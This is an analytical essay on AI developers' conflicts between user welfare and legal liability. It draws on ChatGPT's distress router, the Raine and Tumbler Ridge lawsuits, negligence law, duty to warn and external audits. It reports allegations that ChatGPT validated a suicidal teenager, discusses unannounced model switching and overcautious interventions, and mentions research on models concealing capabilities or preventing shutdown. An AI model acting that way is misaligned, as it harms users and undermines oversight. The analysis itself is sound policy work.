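# Can an AI developer resolve conflicts between its users' interests and its own liability, and what would an external audit add?

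## The conflict and the argument about who can settle it

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) decide how their systems treat users. Many of these decisions also affect the company's legal risk, because someone who is harmed may sue and a regulator may impose a fine. Often the choice that is better for the user is also legally safer for the company. When the user's interests and the company's conflict, the company normally decides which to put first. Critics argue that no internal change can make the company a fair judge of that question, and they want independent auditors to examine what it does. Defenders of the companies' safety teams reply that only insiders know enough and can act fast enough to fix problems.

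### When a chatbot should treat a message as a crisis

OpenAI has to choose how strong a sign of distress must be before its chatbot, ChatGPT, changes its behaviour, which can mean showing a crisis helpline, declining part of a request, or passing the message to a more cautious model. OpenAI announced such routing in September 2025 as a safeguard for "acute distress". Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, later described the trigger as "sensitive or emotional topics", a much broader category, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The router switches models message by message, and users learn of the switch only if they ask. Many paying subscribers were furious to lose the model they had chosen, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*.

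Wherever OpenAI sets the threshold for flagging a message as suicidal, it will misjudge some people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and concedes in a footnote that a detector which catches a useful share of unsafe conversations must also flag some harmless ones. At that rate, 500 of every million messages would carry real signs. To illustrate with invented error rates, a sensitive detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everything else would miss 50 real cases and raise about 10,000 false alarms. A stricter detector that catches 60% and wrongly flags 0.1% would raise only about 1,000 false alarms but miss 200 real cases. Statistics can't settle which detector OpenAI should prefer. Clinical expertise can't fully settle it either, since the clinicians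 who rated ChatGPT's responses for OpenAI agreed with one another on what was desirable 71–77% of the time.

A user in danger wants the detector to flag the danger and the answer to help. A user who is writing a novel about suicide, or who is just sad, wants to keep using the model they picked and to know when OpenAI swaps it for another. Both also have an interest in privacy, which grew in May 2026, when OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries". These are short notes about worrying parts of earlier conversations, which the system keeps for a limited time and can use in later conversations.

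The company's lawyers judge the same trigger by the risk of a lawsuit. In August 2025 the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT guided him through tying a noose and offered to help write a suicide note (Claims Journal, 2025). OpenAI answered that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). Those referrals are evidence for the defence whether or not they helped him. A needless referral rarely gives anyone grounds to sue. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* explains that negligence law imposes a duty to avoid purely emotional or economic harm only in narrow circumstances. A lawyer concerned only with liability would therefore want a sensitive detector and frequent referrals.

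That inference from incentives does not prove that lawyers set OpenAI's trigger. A sensitive detector may also save lives. Angry subscribers cancel, which gives the company a reason to make the detector less sensitive. OpenAI says it aims to avoid "overreacting in ordinary conversations", and in its own tests of everyday chats it found no meaningful user preference between responses with and without the safety summaries.

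### Liability and the negligence claim

*User interests* are what people stand to gain or lose from using an AI system: safety, useful help, privacy, honest treatment, and redress when something goes wrong. *Institutional liability* is the company's exposure to lawsuits, fines and enforcement for harm connected with its product. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) presents the argument that this exposure gives a company a financial reason to look for risks before release. The exposure is now considerable. On 14 October 2026, eight US state attorneys general announced separate lawsuits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) analyses those complaints and five from private plaintiffs.

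Negligence is the only kind of tort liability (liability for a civil wrong) that clearly applies to AI developers under existing US law, in Ramakrishnan's reading. Some states may come to treat AI models as products and apply the stricter rules of product liability, but that question is open. A person who sues for negligence has to establish four things:

- Duty: the developer owed the injured person reasonable care.
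- Breach: the developer took less care than that.
- Causation: the lack of care brought about the harm.
- Damage: the harm is of a kind the law compensates, such as death or physical injury.

In the Raine case, OpenAI disputes causation, pointing to risk factors that the teenager himself had said predated his use of ChatGPT by years. To decide whether a developer breached its duty, a court also needs a standard of reasonable care. Violation of a safety statute is powerful evidence for the claimant, according to Lawfare, a US legal publication, and courts also look at the industry's safety standards. Where no statute exists, claimants may cite the company's own AI policies as the standard it failed to meet. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, warns companies about this risk, which gives a lawyer reason to care how a safety team words its promises.

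Courts have yet to settle much of this. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law, an organisation that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits accusing OpenAI of negligence, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. Families were still in a San Francisco court in late 2026 to find out whether the law can hold the company responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

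### Who does the checking

*Internal reform* is any change a developer makes within its own organisation, such as setting up a safety team, an internal audit unit or a board committee. An *external audit* is an examination by an independent third party that has access to non-public information and reports a conclusion. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) defines auditing as a systematic and independent process of gathering and weighing evidence and reporting the result to the relevant people. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds deep and secure access to non-public information. A university researcher who tests the public version of ChatGPT is independent but sees only what any user sees, so the work is not an audit under this second definition.

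People in the field also classify assessments by the examiner's tie to the company. In a first-party assessment, the developer examines itself. In a second-party assessment, the examiner is outside the company but has a relationship with it, such as a customer checking a supplier or a contractor working to the developer's brief. A third-party examiner has no stake in the result. OpenAI's automated scoring of its own model is first-party. The more than 170 clinicians who helped with the 2025 update are harder to classify. They brought outside judgement but worked within OpenAI's project, on problems OpenAI had framed, so "second-party" is probably the fairest description.

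### The critics' argument and the defenders' answer

The critics' argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. The company defines the standard. A developer selects the risk categories, sets the thresholds and judges its own safeguards sufficient, as Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, puts it. OpenAI wrote the guides (it calls them "taxonomies") that separate a good ChatGPT response to a distressed user from a bad one.
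2. The company evaluates itself. OpenAI reported that its updated model fell short of those taxonomies 65% to 80% less often than before, and OpenAI made the estimate. Better methods do not cure this, according to *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), because the evaluator and the evaluated are still the same entity. The paper compares the situation to a company auditing its own financial statements.
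3. Those who evaluate gain from a good result. Brundage and colleagues call this a structural conflict of interest: the company is chasing capability, speed and market position while it decides whether its own system is too risky to release. Safety staff can come under pressure to narrow their tests or to sign off early.
4. So changes made inside the company leave the conflict in place. A new committee applies the company's standard to the company's measurements, and its members answer to the company. Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital rights group, argues that internal principles remain open to reinterpretation whenever they collide with financial aims.

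This conclusion assumes, though the critics usually don't say so, that no internal reform can change who writes the standard, who measures or who gains. Some reforms plainly could. OpenAI might adopt a threshold written by an outside medical body, or stop paying its safety staff in shares. The critics' best reply is that a company can undo such a reform as easily as it made it, and will do so when the reform starts to cost money. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI systems while they run, argues that regulated companies cannot supply an independent authority where they are the only standard-setters, but that an industry body might if it set up accredited laboratories or independent auditors.

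The critics' argument is also narrower than it may sound. Singhal accepts that safeguards built into the model are necessary and leaves open how well they work. A company with a conflict of interest may still put the crisis trigger in the right place, but outsiders have no good way to tell whether it has.

Defenders of internal safety work can answer point by point.

1. Insiders have the knowledge. They know how the system was trained, what it did in last month's failures and which fixes made things worse. Regulators rarely have the expertise to design the tests, as *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* concedes while arguing for independence.
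2. Insiders have the access. OpenAI can measure its model on real conversations as well as in staged tests. Outside assessors, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge, often see too little to judge a risk at all.
3. Insiders are fast. OpenAI's 2025 figures compare a new version of its model with one from 15 August of the same year, barely ten weeks before it published them. AI products change so often that an auditor's accurate conclusion can mislead within days or weeks.
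4. Insiders have the power to change the product. An auditor can report that the crisis trigger is in the wrong place, but someone at OpenAI has to move it.
5. Outside bodies have conflicts of their own. An auditor that a developer picks has reason to keep that developer happy, which is the complaint in AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Consumer Reports (2023), a consumer organisation that supports external audits, likewise cautioned that third-party auditors might not always be disinterested.
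6. So the people who can best look after the user are inside the company, and reform should strengthen them.

Outside scrutiny may also make a company less candid, because people write more frankly when they don't expect outsiders to read their work. Commenters cited in *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024), by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), credited self-assessment with finding risks, building a company's skills and giving outside evaluators something to work from. NTIA also noted that pressure to open up to outsiders may make a company less rigorous in assessing itself. It still concluded that self-assessment is unlikely to be enough, partly because a company may judge itself more leniently than an outsider would.

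The defenders mostly argue about competence and the critics about incentives, and a safety team can be the most capable group in the world on ChatGPT's crisis behaviour while still working for the company being sued. The argument about access is weaker than it looks, because the developer decides how much outsiders see. Auditors' conflicts of interest are a strong objection when the developer selects and pays the auditor, who then gains from a good result just as an employee does, but a much weaker one when somebody else appoints the auditor. The main advocates of auditing want it alongside internal work. Brundage and colleagues describe audits as a complement, and Consumer Reports asked for both. The disagreement is over whether internal work can ever be enough without an outside check. Rules often rely on internal work alone. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power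 Jurisdictions* (2026) found self-assessment in 90 of 136 provisions and an independent third party in only 30.

### What it would mean to resolve the conflict

Some of the quarrel comes from the word "resolve", which can mean removing the conflict, managing it, or making its handling visible.

Removing the conflict means giving the decision to someone who does not gain or lose by the answer. A regulator could do this by writing the rule for the crisis trigger. OpenAI cannot do it through internal reform, because it would still own the product and still be the defendant. An external audit would not remove the conflict either, because the company would still make the decision after the auditor reports.

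Managing the conflict means leaving it in place and limiting its influence. OpenAI could give control of the trigger to staff whose pay does not depend on usage or legal costs, and require its lawyers to put their objections in writing. These internal reforms may work well, but the company will struggle to convince outsiders that it kept to them when doing so became expensive. An auditor who can read the records and interview the staff could check whether it did.

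A company can make its handling of the conflict visible by showing outsiders how it weighed users' interests against its own liability. OpenAI's footnote about false alarms is a modest example, and it would have been a better one with a false-alarm rate. A company can publish such numbers on its own, but readers have to trust them until someone independent checks them.

Critics and defenders of internal reform can both be right about whether it can settle the conflict, because critics usually seem to mean that reform cannot remove the conflict, while defenders usually mean that reform can manage it.

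### Questions for an assessor

A regulator, board member, legislator or user advocate who has to judge a developer's arrangements can ask the following, in this order.

1. In which decisions do user interests and the company's liability pull in different directions?
2. For each of those decisions, who wrote the standard, who took the measurements, and who gains if the result looks good?
3. What can the safety team, internal audit unit or board committee actually stop or change, and who can overrule them?
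4. Which audits do laws and the company's own pledges already require, and do any of them reach these decisions?
5. What should an audit cover, against which criteria and with what access? OpenAI could follow its policy on distressed users to the letter while the policy itself put the trigger in the wrong place, so an auditor who checks only compliance would miss the problem.
6. Who chooses and pays the auditor, and what has to happen after a bad finding? The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly built system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people.

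## Finding where liability and user interests diverge

An assessor can't find the conflict just by listing the decisions that lawyers influenced, because the lawyers' involvement often benefits users. The threat of a lawsuit affects a developer in at least four ways. It gives the company a financial reason to prevent harm. It can also make the company too cautious with users who are in no danger. It can discourage the company from investigating and recording risks, since anything its staff know may later become evidence. And once a user has come to harm, it affects how the company treats that user, or their family, in court.

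### How much caution is too much

Useful prevention and excessive caution come from the same pressure, and an illustrative example with invented numbers shows where one turns into the other.

Suppose ChatGPT's detector gives each message a probability $p$ that the writer is in crisis. Intervening when there is no crisis has a cost, $c_{FP}$ (FP for "false positive"): the user loses the model they wanted, or gets a helpline number in the middle of a short story. Doing nothing when there is a crisis has a cost too, $c_{FN}$ (for "false negative"). If right decisions cost nothing, intervening has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$ and doing nothing has an expected cost of $p\,c_{FN}$. Intervening is the cheaper choice when

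$$p > \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}$$

The threshold depends on whose costs go into the formula.

| Whose costs | Needless intervention | Missed crisis | Threshold for intervening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 | 50 | about 2% |
| Company facing little liability | 1 | 5 | about 17% |
| Company facing heavy liability | 0.1 | 200 | about 0.05% |

The company with little liability loses annoyed customers when it intervenes needlessly, but gets only some bad publicity when it misses a crisis. For the company with heavy liability, a missed crisis may lead to a ruinous verdict, while a needless referral carries little legal risk.

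If 1,000 messages each have a 5% chance of coming from someone in crisis, the company with little liability leaves them all alone and misses 50 crises. By users' own reckoning, this does 2,500 units of harm, while intervening every time would have done 950. If the chance is 0.5%, the company with heavy liability intervenes every time and does 995 units of harm, while leaving the messages alone would have done 250. More liability can correct the first company's neglect. If lawsuits raised its cost for a missed crisis from 5 to 50, its threshold for intervening would match the users' exactly. Any liability beyond that would make users worse off.

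The threshold depends only on the ratio of the weights a company gives the two errors. A company that cares little about either, and gives a needless intervention a weight of 0.1 and a missed crisis a weight of 5, also arrives at 2%. An assessor who knows only the threshold therefore can't tell why the company chose it.

The example also assumes that interventions work. If a helpline message averts only a fifth of the harm, the users' threshold rises to about 9%, because they put up with the same interruptions for less benefit. The company's threshold barely changes if a jury will give it credit for the referral whether or not the referral helped. Liability and user interests therefore probably diverge most when interventions are weak.

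The users' figures of 1 and 50 are guesses, and choosing them is partly a moral decision, because the person who suffers a needless intervention is usually not the person whose crisis goes unnoticed.

### ChatGPT's safety router

In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a router that temporarily sends sensitive messages to a reasoning model or to GPT-5. Nick Turley compared this to how OpenAI already sent questions that need extra thought to its reasoning models, in a statement reproduced on the blog of Willison (2025), a software developer.

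Switching models is a milder intervention than refusing or calling the police, so it justifies a lower threshold. If users hardly minded the switch, and it harmed them by 0.1 in the units above instead of 1, their own threshold would fall from 2% to about 0.2%. A trigger as broad as "sensitive and emotional topics" could then be right.

TechRadar reported that subscribers were furious about being switched to a different model. OpenAI had some warning that they would object. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, users complained so much about the new model's muted tone that the company partly restored the old one within 24 hours, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Friend or Tool?* (2025). A month later, OpenAI's router could send people who had chosen the older, warmer model to GPT-5 when they were most emotional.

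The router launched about a month after the Raine family sued, though the timing doesn't prove that lawyers asked for it. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights notes that friendly chatbots increase engagement and revenue, so liability may have usefully offset the incentive to make chatbots friendly.

OpenAI's choice to name the active model only when a user asked is harder to defend. A visible notice at each switch would have added little to the company's legal risk and served users' interest in honest treatment. The best argument against a notice is that someone in distress might take it as a rebuke and stop talking, but OpenAI could have tested whether that happens.

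### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine's parents make claims about both his conversations with ChatGPT and the release of the model. They say that when their son wrote that life was meaningless, ChatGPT told him that this "makes sense in its own dark way". They allege that the chatbot was working as designed when it encouraged and validated whatever he expressed.

In their complaint, which Ramakrishnan summarises, the parents allege that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, moved the launch of GPT-4o to 13 May 2024 to beat Google's Gemini by one day. They say this squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week, and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time for red teaming, in which testers try to provoke a system into harmful behaviour.

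In its answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI said it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly before release, including on users' mental health, and that the model had passed, as a published scorecard showed. It also said it had built reasonable guardrails and kept testing after the release.

Both sides rely on evidence from OpenAI's own safety work. OpenAI's best evidence of care is its test results, although it set the test itself. The safety staff asked for more time and did not get it, which may be the family's best evidence of carelessness. Without that request, the family would have less to allege, but Adam would have been no safer.

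OpenAI disputes causation by arguing that Adam's troubles began before he used ChatGPT. Any defendant may argue that something else caused the harm, but this argument relies partly on what a teenager had said about his own state of mind. His openness now helps OpenAI's defence. A user who foresaw that might confide less, which would give ChatGPT less chance of recognising a crisis.

The families suing OpenAI were still waiting for a ruling on its liability in late 2026, and some similar cases will end without one. Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle five suits, including *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the first major one. A settlement can pay a family sooner than a trial would, but it leaves no ruling on what reasonable care requires.

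In every case Ramakrishnan found of an injury from dangerous model behaviour, the developer's defence was that it had taken reasonable precautions, not that nobody could have predicted or prevented the injury. This gives some support to the idea that liability encourages prevention, because a company that expects to defend its precautions needs to have taken some.

### Why knowledge can cost a company

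Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, worries most about how liability affects what companies choose to find out. A company that tests its product and finds a danger creates evidence that the product can cause harm and that the company knew. Evidence that it knew exposes the company to punitive damages (money meant to punish, on top of compensation). Companies can avoid creating this evidence by not testing, but they also have some reason to test, because they can present their diligence as reasonable care.

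Suppose an OpenAI researcher proposes a study of whether long late-night conversations leave vulnerable users worse off. Users would benefit from having the study done and any problem it finds fixed. But a lawyer who thinks only about liability may prefer that the study never start, because finding no effect would reassure the company only a little, while finding harm would document that OpenAI knew of the risk before any later death involving such a conversation.

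Lawyers know this pattern from suits over toxic substances. Ramakrishnan expects it to be stronger in AI, for two reasons. First, regulators can require the makers of chemicals and cars to test their products or disclose the dangers, which partly offsets the temptation to stay ignorant, but he sees no comparable regime for AI. Second, most of the expertise is inside the AI companies, so if they don't look for a new kind of harm, there may be nobody else who can.

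This argument rests on incentives and on evidence from other industries. It predicts a pressure on AI developers but does not show that any of them has dropped a study because of it. Ramakrishnan himself says it would be a mistake to treat these companies as driven entirely by self-interest. Two months after the Raine family sued, OpenAI published its estimates of how many users show signs of suicidal thinking, which a company that had decided to know as little as possible would not do.

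### The defence of negligence law

Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, would be at best a partial solution. It has been proposed on the reasoning that evidence of carelessness can't hurt a developer if care no longer matters. But juries would still award more against a company that had known of a danger, and evidence of causation would become more threatening because a claimant would no longer have to prove carelessness as well.

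He gives the example of a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights, the numbers that anyone would need to run it. The company's own servers log how customers use a model, but a published model may leave no logs, so the victim of a cyberattack will struggle to prove that the attacker used it. Publishing is therefore legally safer for the company, even though it is the riskier way to release the model. But under negligence law, at least, a company that published the weights without good reason could be found careless for doing so.

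Strict liability also gives less weight to a product's benefits to people other than its maker. In the threshold example, a company would pay damages for missed crises but not for needless interventions, so it would tend to set the trigger too low. A jury in a negligence case can consider whether the trigger was reasonable given both kinds of error.

Another argument concerns harm too large for the company to pay for. In one of Ramakrishnan's illustrations, a developer worth $5 billion risks causing $200 billion of damage. It can buy one of three safety regimes:

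| Safety regime | Price | Remaining risk | Price plus expected damage | Price plus the company's own expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

The last two columns follow from his figures. Society would want the comprehensive regime. A selfish company under strict liability buys the basic one, because it can't lose more than the $5 billion it has. Under negligence law, if a court would accept the advanced regime as reasonable care, the company prefers that regime to the basic one because it can escape liability for $50 million. If the court would accept only the comprehensive regime, which costs $200 million, the company finds it too expensive, chooses the basic one and risks liability. Negligence law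 does better than strict liability here, but the company still doesn't choose the comprehensive regime, and Ramakrishnan accepts that no form of tort liability gives adequate incentives once the damage would bankrupt the company.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability, objects that negligence depends on whether the company skipped a reasonable precaution, and that none exists for dangers that current science can't predict or prevent. A claimant also has to show that the missing precaution would have prevented the injury, which is hard when nobody can trace what happened inside the model. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can itself be negligent, and that courts often require less proof of causation when the carelessness is clear. His reply is more convincing for a chatbot that encourages suicide, where a jury can see that something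 went badly wrong, than for a subtler harm that builds up over months.

Ramakrishnan would also change negligence law. If a carelessly released chatbot talks to a child in a sexualised way and causes severe distress without physical injury, existing law usually gives the child no claim. He wants courts to fill that gap by borrowing from criminal law and the law of intentional wrongs. He also proposes a "malfunction" rule, under which someone who shows that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way could take the case to a jury without further proof of carelessness. The rule is meant to spare claimants expense, but it would also make having no damaging records less of a protection for the company, because claimants would no longer need to find evidence in its files.

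### The case for neutral experts

Legislators could try to give developers a financial reason to look for harms. Ramakrishnan suggests that a developer that loses a suit should pay extra damages if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or had not hired independent investigators to look for harms of that kind. After a catastrophe, directors who had failed to hire such investigators could be personally liable.

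He doubts that this would be enough, because any exposure to liability gives a company some reason to avoid learning about its risks. So he wants the law to require developers to investigate those risks, and to give government officials or "credibly neutral third-party experts" the power to check that they do it properly before anyone is hurt.

Neutral experts may be scarce. Former employees of the big developers founded many of the leading independent testing organisations, and Ramakrishnan thinks it reasonable to assume that many of these founders still hold shares or options in their old firms. Testers also need the developers' permission to use their systems, so they have a reason not to offend the developers.

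An outside investigator can prevent a company from choosing not to look for these conflicts, but the investigator's report may be as useful to a claimant as an internal memo would have been, so the company still has a motive to show the investigator as little as it can. An audit will therefore need a right of access that doesn't depend on the company's goodwill, unless legislators reduce the legal risk of disclosure with a liability shield, which might leave injured users to bear the losses.

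### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, shot her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed an educational assistant and five students at her former school before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 after she described scenarios involving gun violence. Staff had discussed telling the police, but the company decided not to. According to *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026), OpenAI said the conversations did not meet its threshold for a report, which requires evidence of an immediate risk of severe physical harm to others. Van Rootselaar later opened a second account.

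Victims and their families have sued OpenAI for negligence and for aiding and abetting the shooter. British Columbia sued in September 2026, asserting that "one telephone call" to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police could have prevented the attack (Owen, *B.C. sues OpenAI*, 2026). Relying on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, the province alleges that safety staff recommended the call and that Altman and other leaders overruled them (Bot Mutiny, *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting*, 2026). It seeks damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence.

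OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suits, arguing that it had no legal duty to alert the police. In filings described in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), the company also says that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, and that the plaintiffs quote her conversations selectively. After a run of cautious answers, she wrote that she disliked the newer version and would use another AI model, and her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%.

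The counts of refusals and referrals help show whether ChatGPT helped her, but they are much less useful for judging whether OpenAI should have called the police in June. The fall in her use is hard for either side to cite as evidence, because a dangerous user who moves to a competitor reduces OpenAI's liability without becoming any less dangerous to others.

Much of OpenAI's difficulty arises because it ran a detector, had people read the results, and argued about what to do. Had it done none of this, it would have no decision of June 2025 to explain. Monitoring is also at issue in a suit against Google, in which Jonathan Gavalas's father alleges that Google's systems flagged his son's account 38 times in five weeks before the son's suicide, and that Google never restricted it. Lior warns that a broad duty to act on such flags might tempt companies to stop monitoring, although courts would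 probably reject deliberate blindness as a defence.

The litigation has also brought OpenAI into conflict with the people of Tumbler Ridge over information and venue. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the company had refused to give the province the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The victims had chosen to sue in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters. In September OpenAI filed dozens of motions arguing that the cases belonged in Canada, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). This is an ordinary argument for a defendant and reasonable on its face.

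OpenAI also asked the court to keep the chat logs sealed. It cited the continuing police investigation, provincial privacy law and the Stored Communications Act, a US law that limits the disclosure of electronic messages. On 3 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley found none of these reasons sufficient. Neither the police nor any other public body in the province had asked for sealing, and the province opposed it. She allowed narrow redactions of instructions on making weapons and references to third parties. The two sides still had to settle what would happen to the complete logs.

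Privacy is a real user interest, and a chat log can expose people who had nothing to do with a crime. But OpenAI's argument for privacy would also have kept damaging evidence from the public. The judge could distinguish users' interest in privacy from OpenAI's own interest because she could ask the people whose privacy was supposedly at stake.

After the shooting, Altman published a letter saying he was "deeply sorry" that OpenAI had not alerted the police. The company's motion to dismiss is consistent with the letter, since a person can regret a failure that broke no law. But the motion would have disappointed a user advocate who took the letter as a promise about how OpenAI would treat the victims in court. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026) that OpenAI had filed the motion weeks before a less redacted version became public on 7 December.

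### Whether a company should have a duty to warn

The argument over reporting users to the police goes back to *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. Prosenjit Poddar, a psychiatric outpatient, told his doctors that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. They notified the campus police, who released him after he promised to stay away from her. He later killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who determines, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger to a reasonably identifiable victim must take reasonable care to protect that person. Therapists in California now satisfy the duty by making reasonable efforts to notify the victim and the police. By Lior's count, 29 US states impose such a duty, 17 permit a warning without requiring one, and four have neither rule.

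Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, would extend a narrow version of therapists' duty to warn to AI companies. Like a therapist, a company may have information about a danger that nobody else has. It owes its users less confidentiality than a therapist owes a patient, so a warning would be a less serious breach. Courts could also treat the question as ordinary negligence, without deciding whether software is a product or what went on inside the model. Lior thinks OpenAI's case is relatively straightforward because software flagged the conversations and people then read them.

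The first objection is that violence is hard to predict. Even trained therapists struggle to foresee it, and content reviewers at an AI company know the user only through text. The number of users makes the problem worse. Suppose that one user in a million is planning an attack, and that a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. Among 100 million users, it would find 90 of the 100 planners and flag about 100,000 other people. Human reviewers would then have to find roughly one real case in every 1,100 flagged. If they passed on only the most alarming 1%, the police would still receive reports on about 1,000 people, nearly all of them harmless.

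A police visit harms an innocent person far more than a helpline number does, and some users, including fiction writers and people who need help, would stop discussing anything dark. A broad duty would also give companies a reason to watch everyone more closely and give governments a supply of private information.

OpenAI argues that it lacks the therapist's special duty, which depends on a serious threat against a readily identifiable person. A plan to attack a school may not name anyone. Since *Tarasoff*, some American courts have asked only whether the harm was foreseeable, while others have required a closer link to a particular victim. OpenAI also denies a duty to warn in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It also says in that case that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.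 That claim is harder to make about Tumbler Ridge, where staff had read the conversations and banned the account, although knowing that a user is alarming is not the same as knowing that she will attack.

Lior answers the objections about scale and privacy by limiting the duty to conversations that automated systems have already flagged. This deals with much of the surveillance problem, but it gives companies even less incentive to look for danger, because they could shrink their duty by flagging less. *Tarasoff* avoided that by covering both what a therapist did determine and what the therapist *should* have determined. If courts applied the same standard to a chatbot company, they would have to decide how much monitoring is enough, and the surveillance problem would return. Any duty to warn therefore has to trade some privacy against some of the incentive to look for danger.

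A company can't decide when to report a user by considering users' interests alone, because the people most at risk if it stays silent may never have used the product. Under present law, a company that stays silent faces uncertain liability, while one that reports too readily is sure to annoy its customers. Companies therefore have reason to set a high threshold for reporting, such as OpenAI's requirement of immediate risk. If courts recognise a duty to report and award large damages for attacks that companies failed to report, companies may start reporting anyone who sounds alarming.

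### Signs for an assessor

Since very different motives can produce the same threshold, an assessor needs to see how the company reached it.

| Effect of liability | Signs in the company's records and conduct | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| It pays for prevention | After finding a harm, the company changes the product and checks whether fewer people come to harm | The change may have been good for sales anyway |
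| It makes the company too cautious | Staff count missed crises and keep no count of false alarms; the trigger is lower than clinicians advised; nobody checks whether referrals help | The intervention may be so mild that a low trigger suits users |
| It discourages investigation | Proposed studies end after legal review; staff report worrying findings only by word of mouth; the company deletes logs sooner after a lawsuit | Studies also end for lack of money, and deleting logs can protect privacy |
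| It shapes treatment in court | The company keeps chat logs from a bereaved family, or pleads the privacy of people who have not asked for it | The claim may be weak, and the logs may expose other people |

Dated drafts are the most useful documents. An assessor who can read the trigger that clinicians proposed, the lawyers' comments on it and the trigger that users got can usually tell which way the lawyers pushed. If there are no drafts of a decision this important, the assessor should ask the staff, separately and in confidence, whether anyone told them not to write things down.

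## Testing who sets the standard, who measures and who gains

An assessor can learn from drafts and interviews how one company made one decision. The critics of internal reform claim that AI developers in general write the standards for their own conduct, measure themselves and gain from a good result. The assessor can check each part of that claim against what developers have published and what outsiders have found.

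### What developers choose in their safety frameworks

A *safety framework* is a published document in which a developer states which severe risks it tracks and what it will do about them. The developer chooses the risk categories, the thresholds at which it will act, and how much risk it will accept once its safeguards are in place. The result is a *self-defined standard*, a rule for acceptable conduct written by the company that has to meet it.

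In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, harm counts as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. When OpenAI rewrote the framework in April 2025, it dropped its separate "low" and "medium" risk levels and began studying new categories, such as whether a model can conceal its capabilities or prevent its own shutdown, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). It also removed persuasion from the framework and would instead restrict political uses in its terms of service and watch for violations, Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model above "medium" risk, but it would now consider releasing "high"-risk models with suitable safeguards, and a "critical"-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one.

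Some of these changes are easy to defend. A dangerous model with strong safeguards may do less harm than a milder one with none, and the new categories widened what OpenAI looks for. The clause about rivals is harder to defend. After a rival releases a dangerous model, another one may make less difference, but the rival's release doesn't make OpenAI's own model safer.

The framework also requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* presents the 2025 text as a stronger explanation of what that means. The online critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* finds it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". If the critique is right, OpenAI decides again what level is enough each time it judges a model.

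Other developers keep the same choices for themselves. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) calls it a "voluntary framework" and says the company learned about its benefits and shortcomings over two years of use. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has a section on external review and an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Meta promises to proceed only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", but Singhal points out that Meta decides what is acceptable. Outsiders have some say, since Meta invites external specialists to workshops where it identifies new catastrophic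 outcomes.

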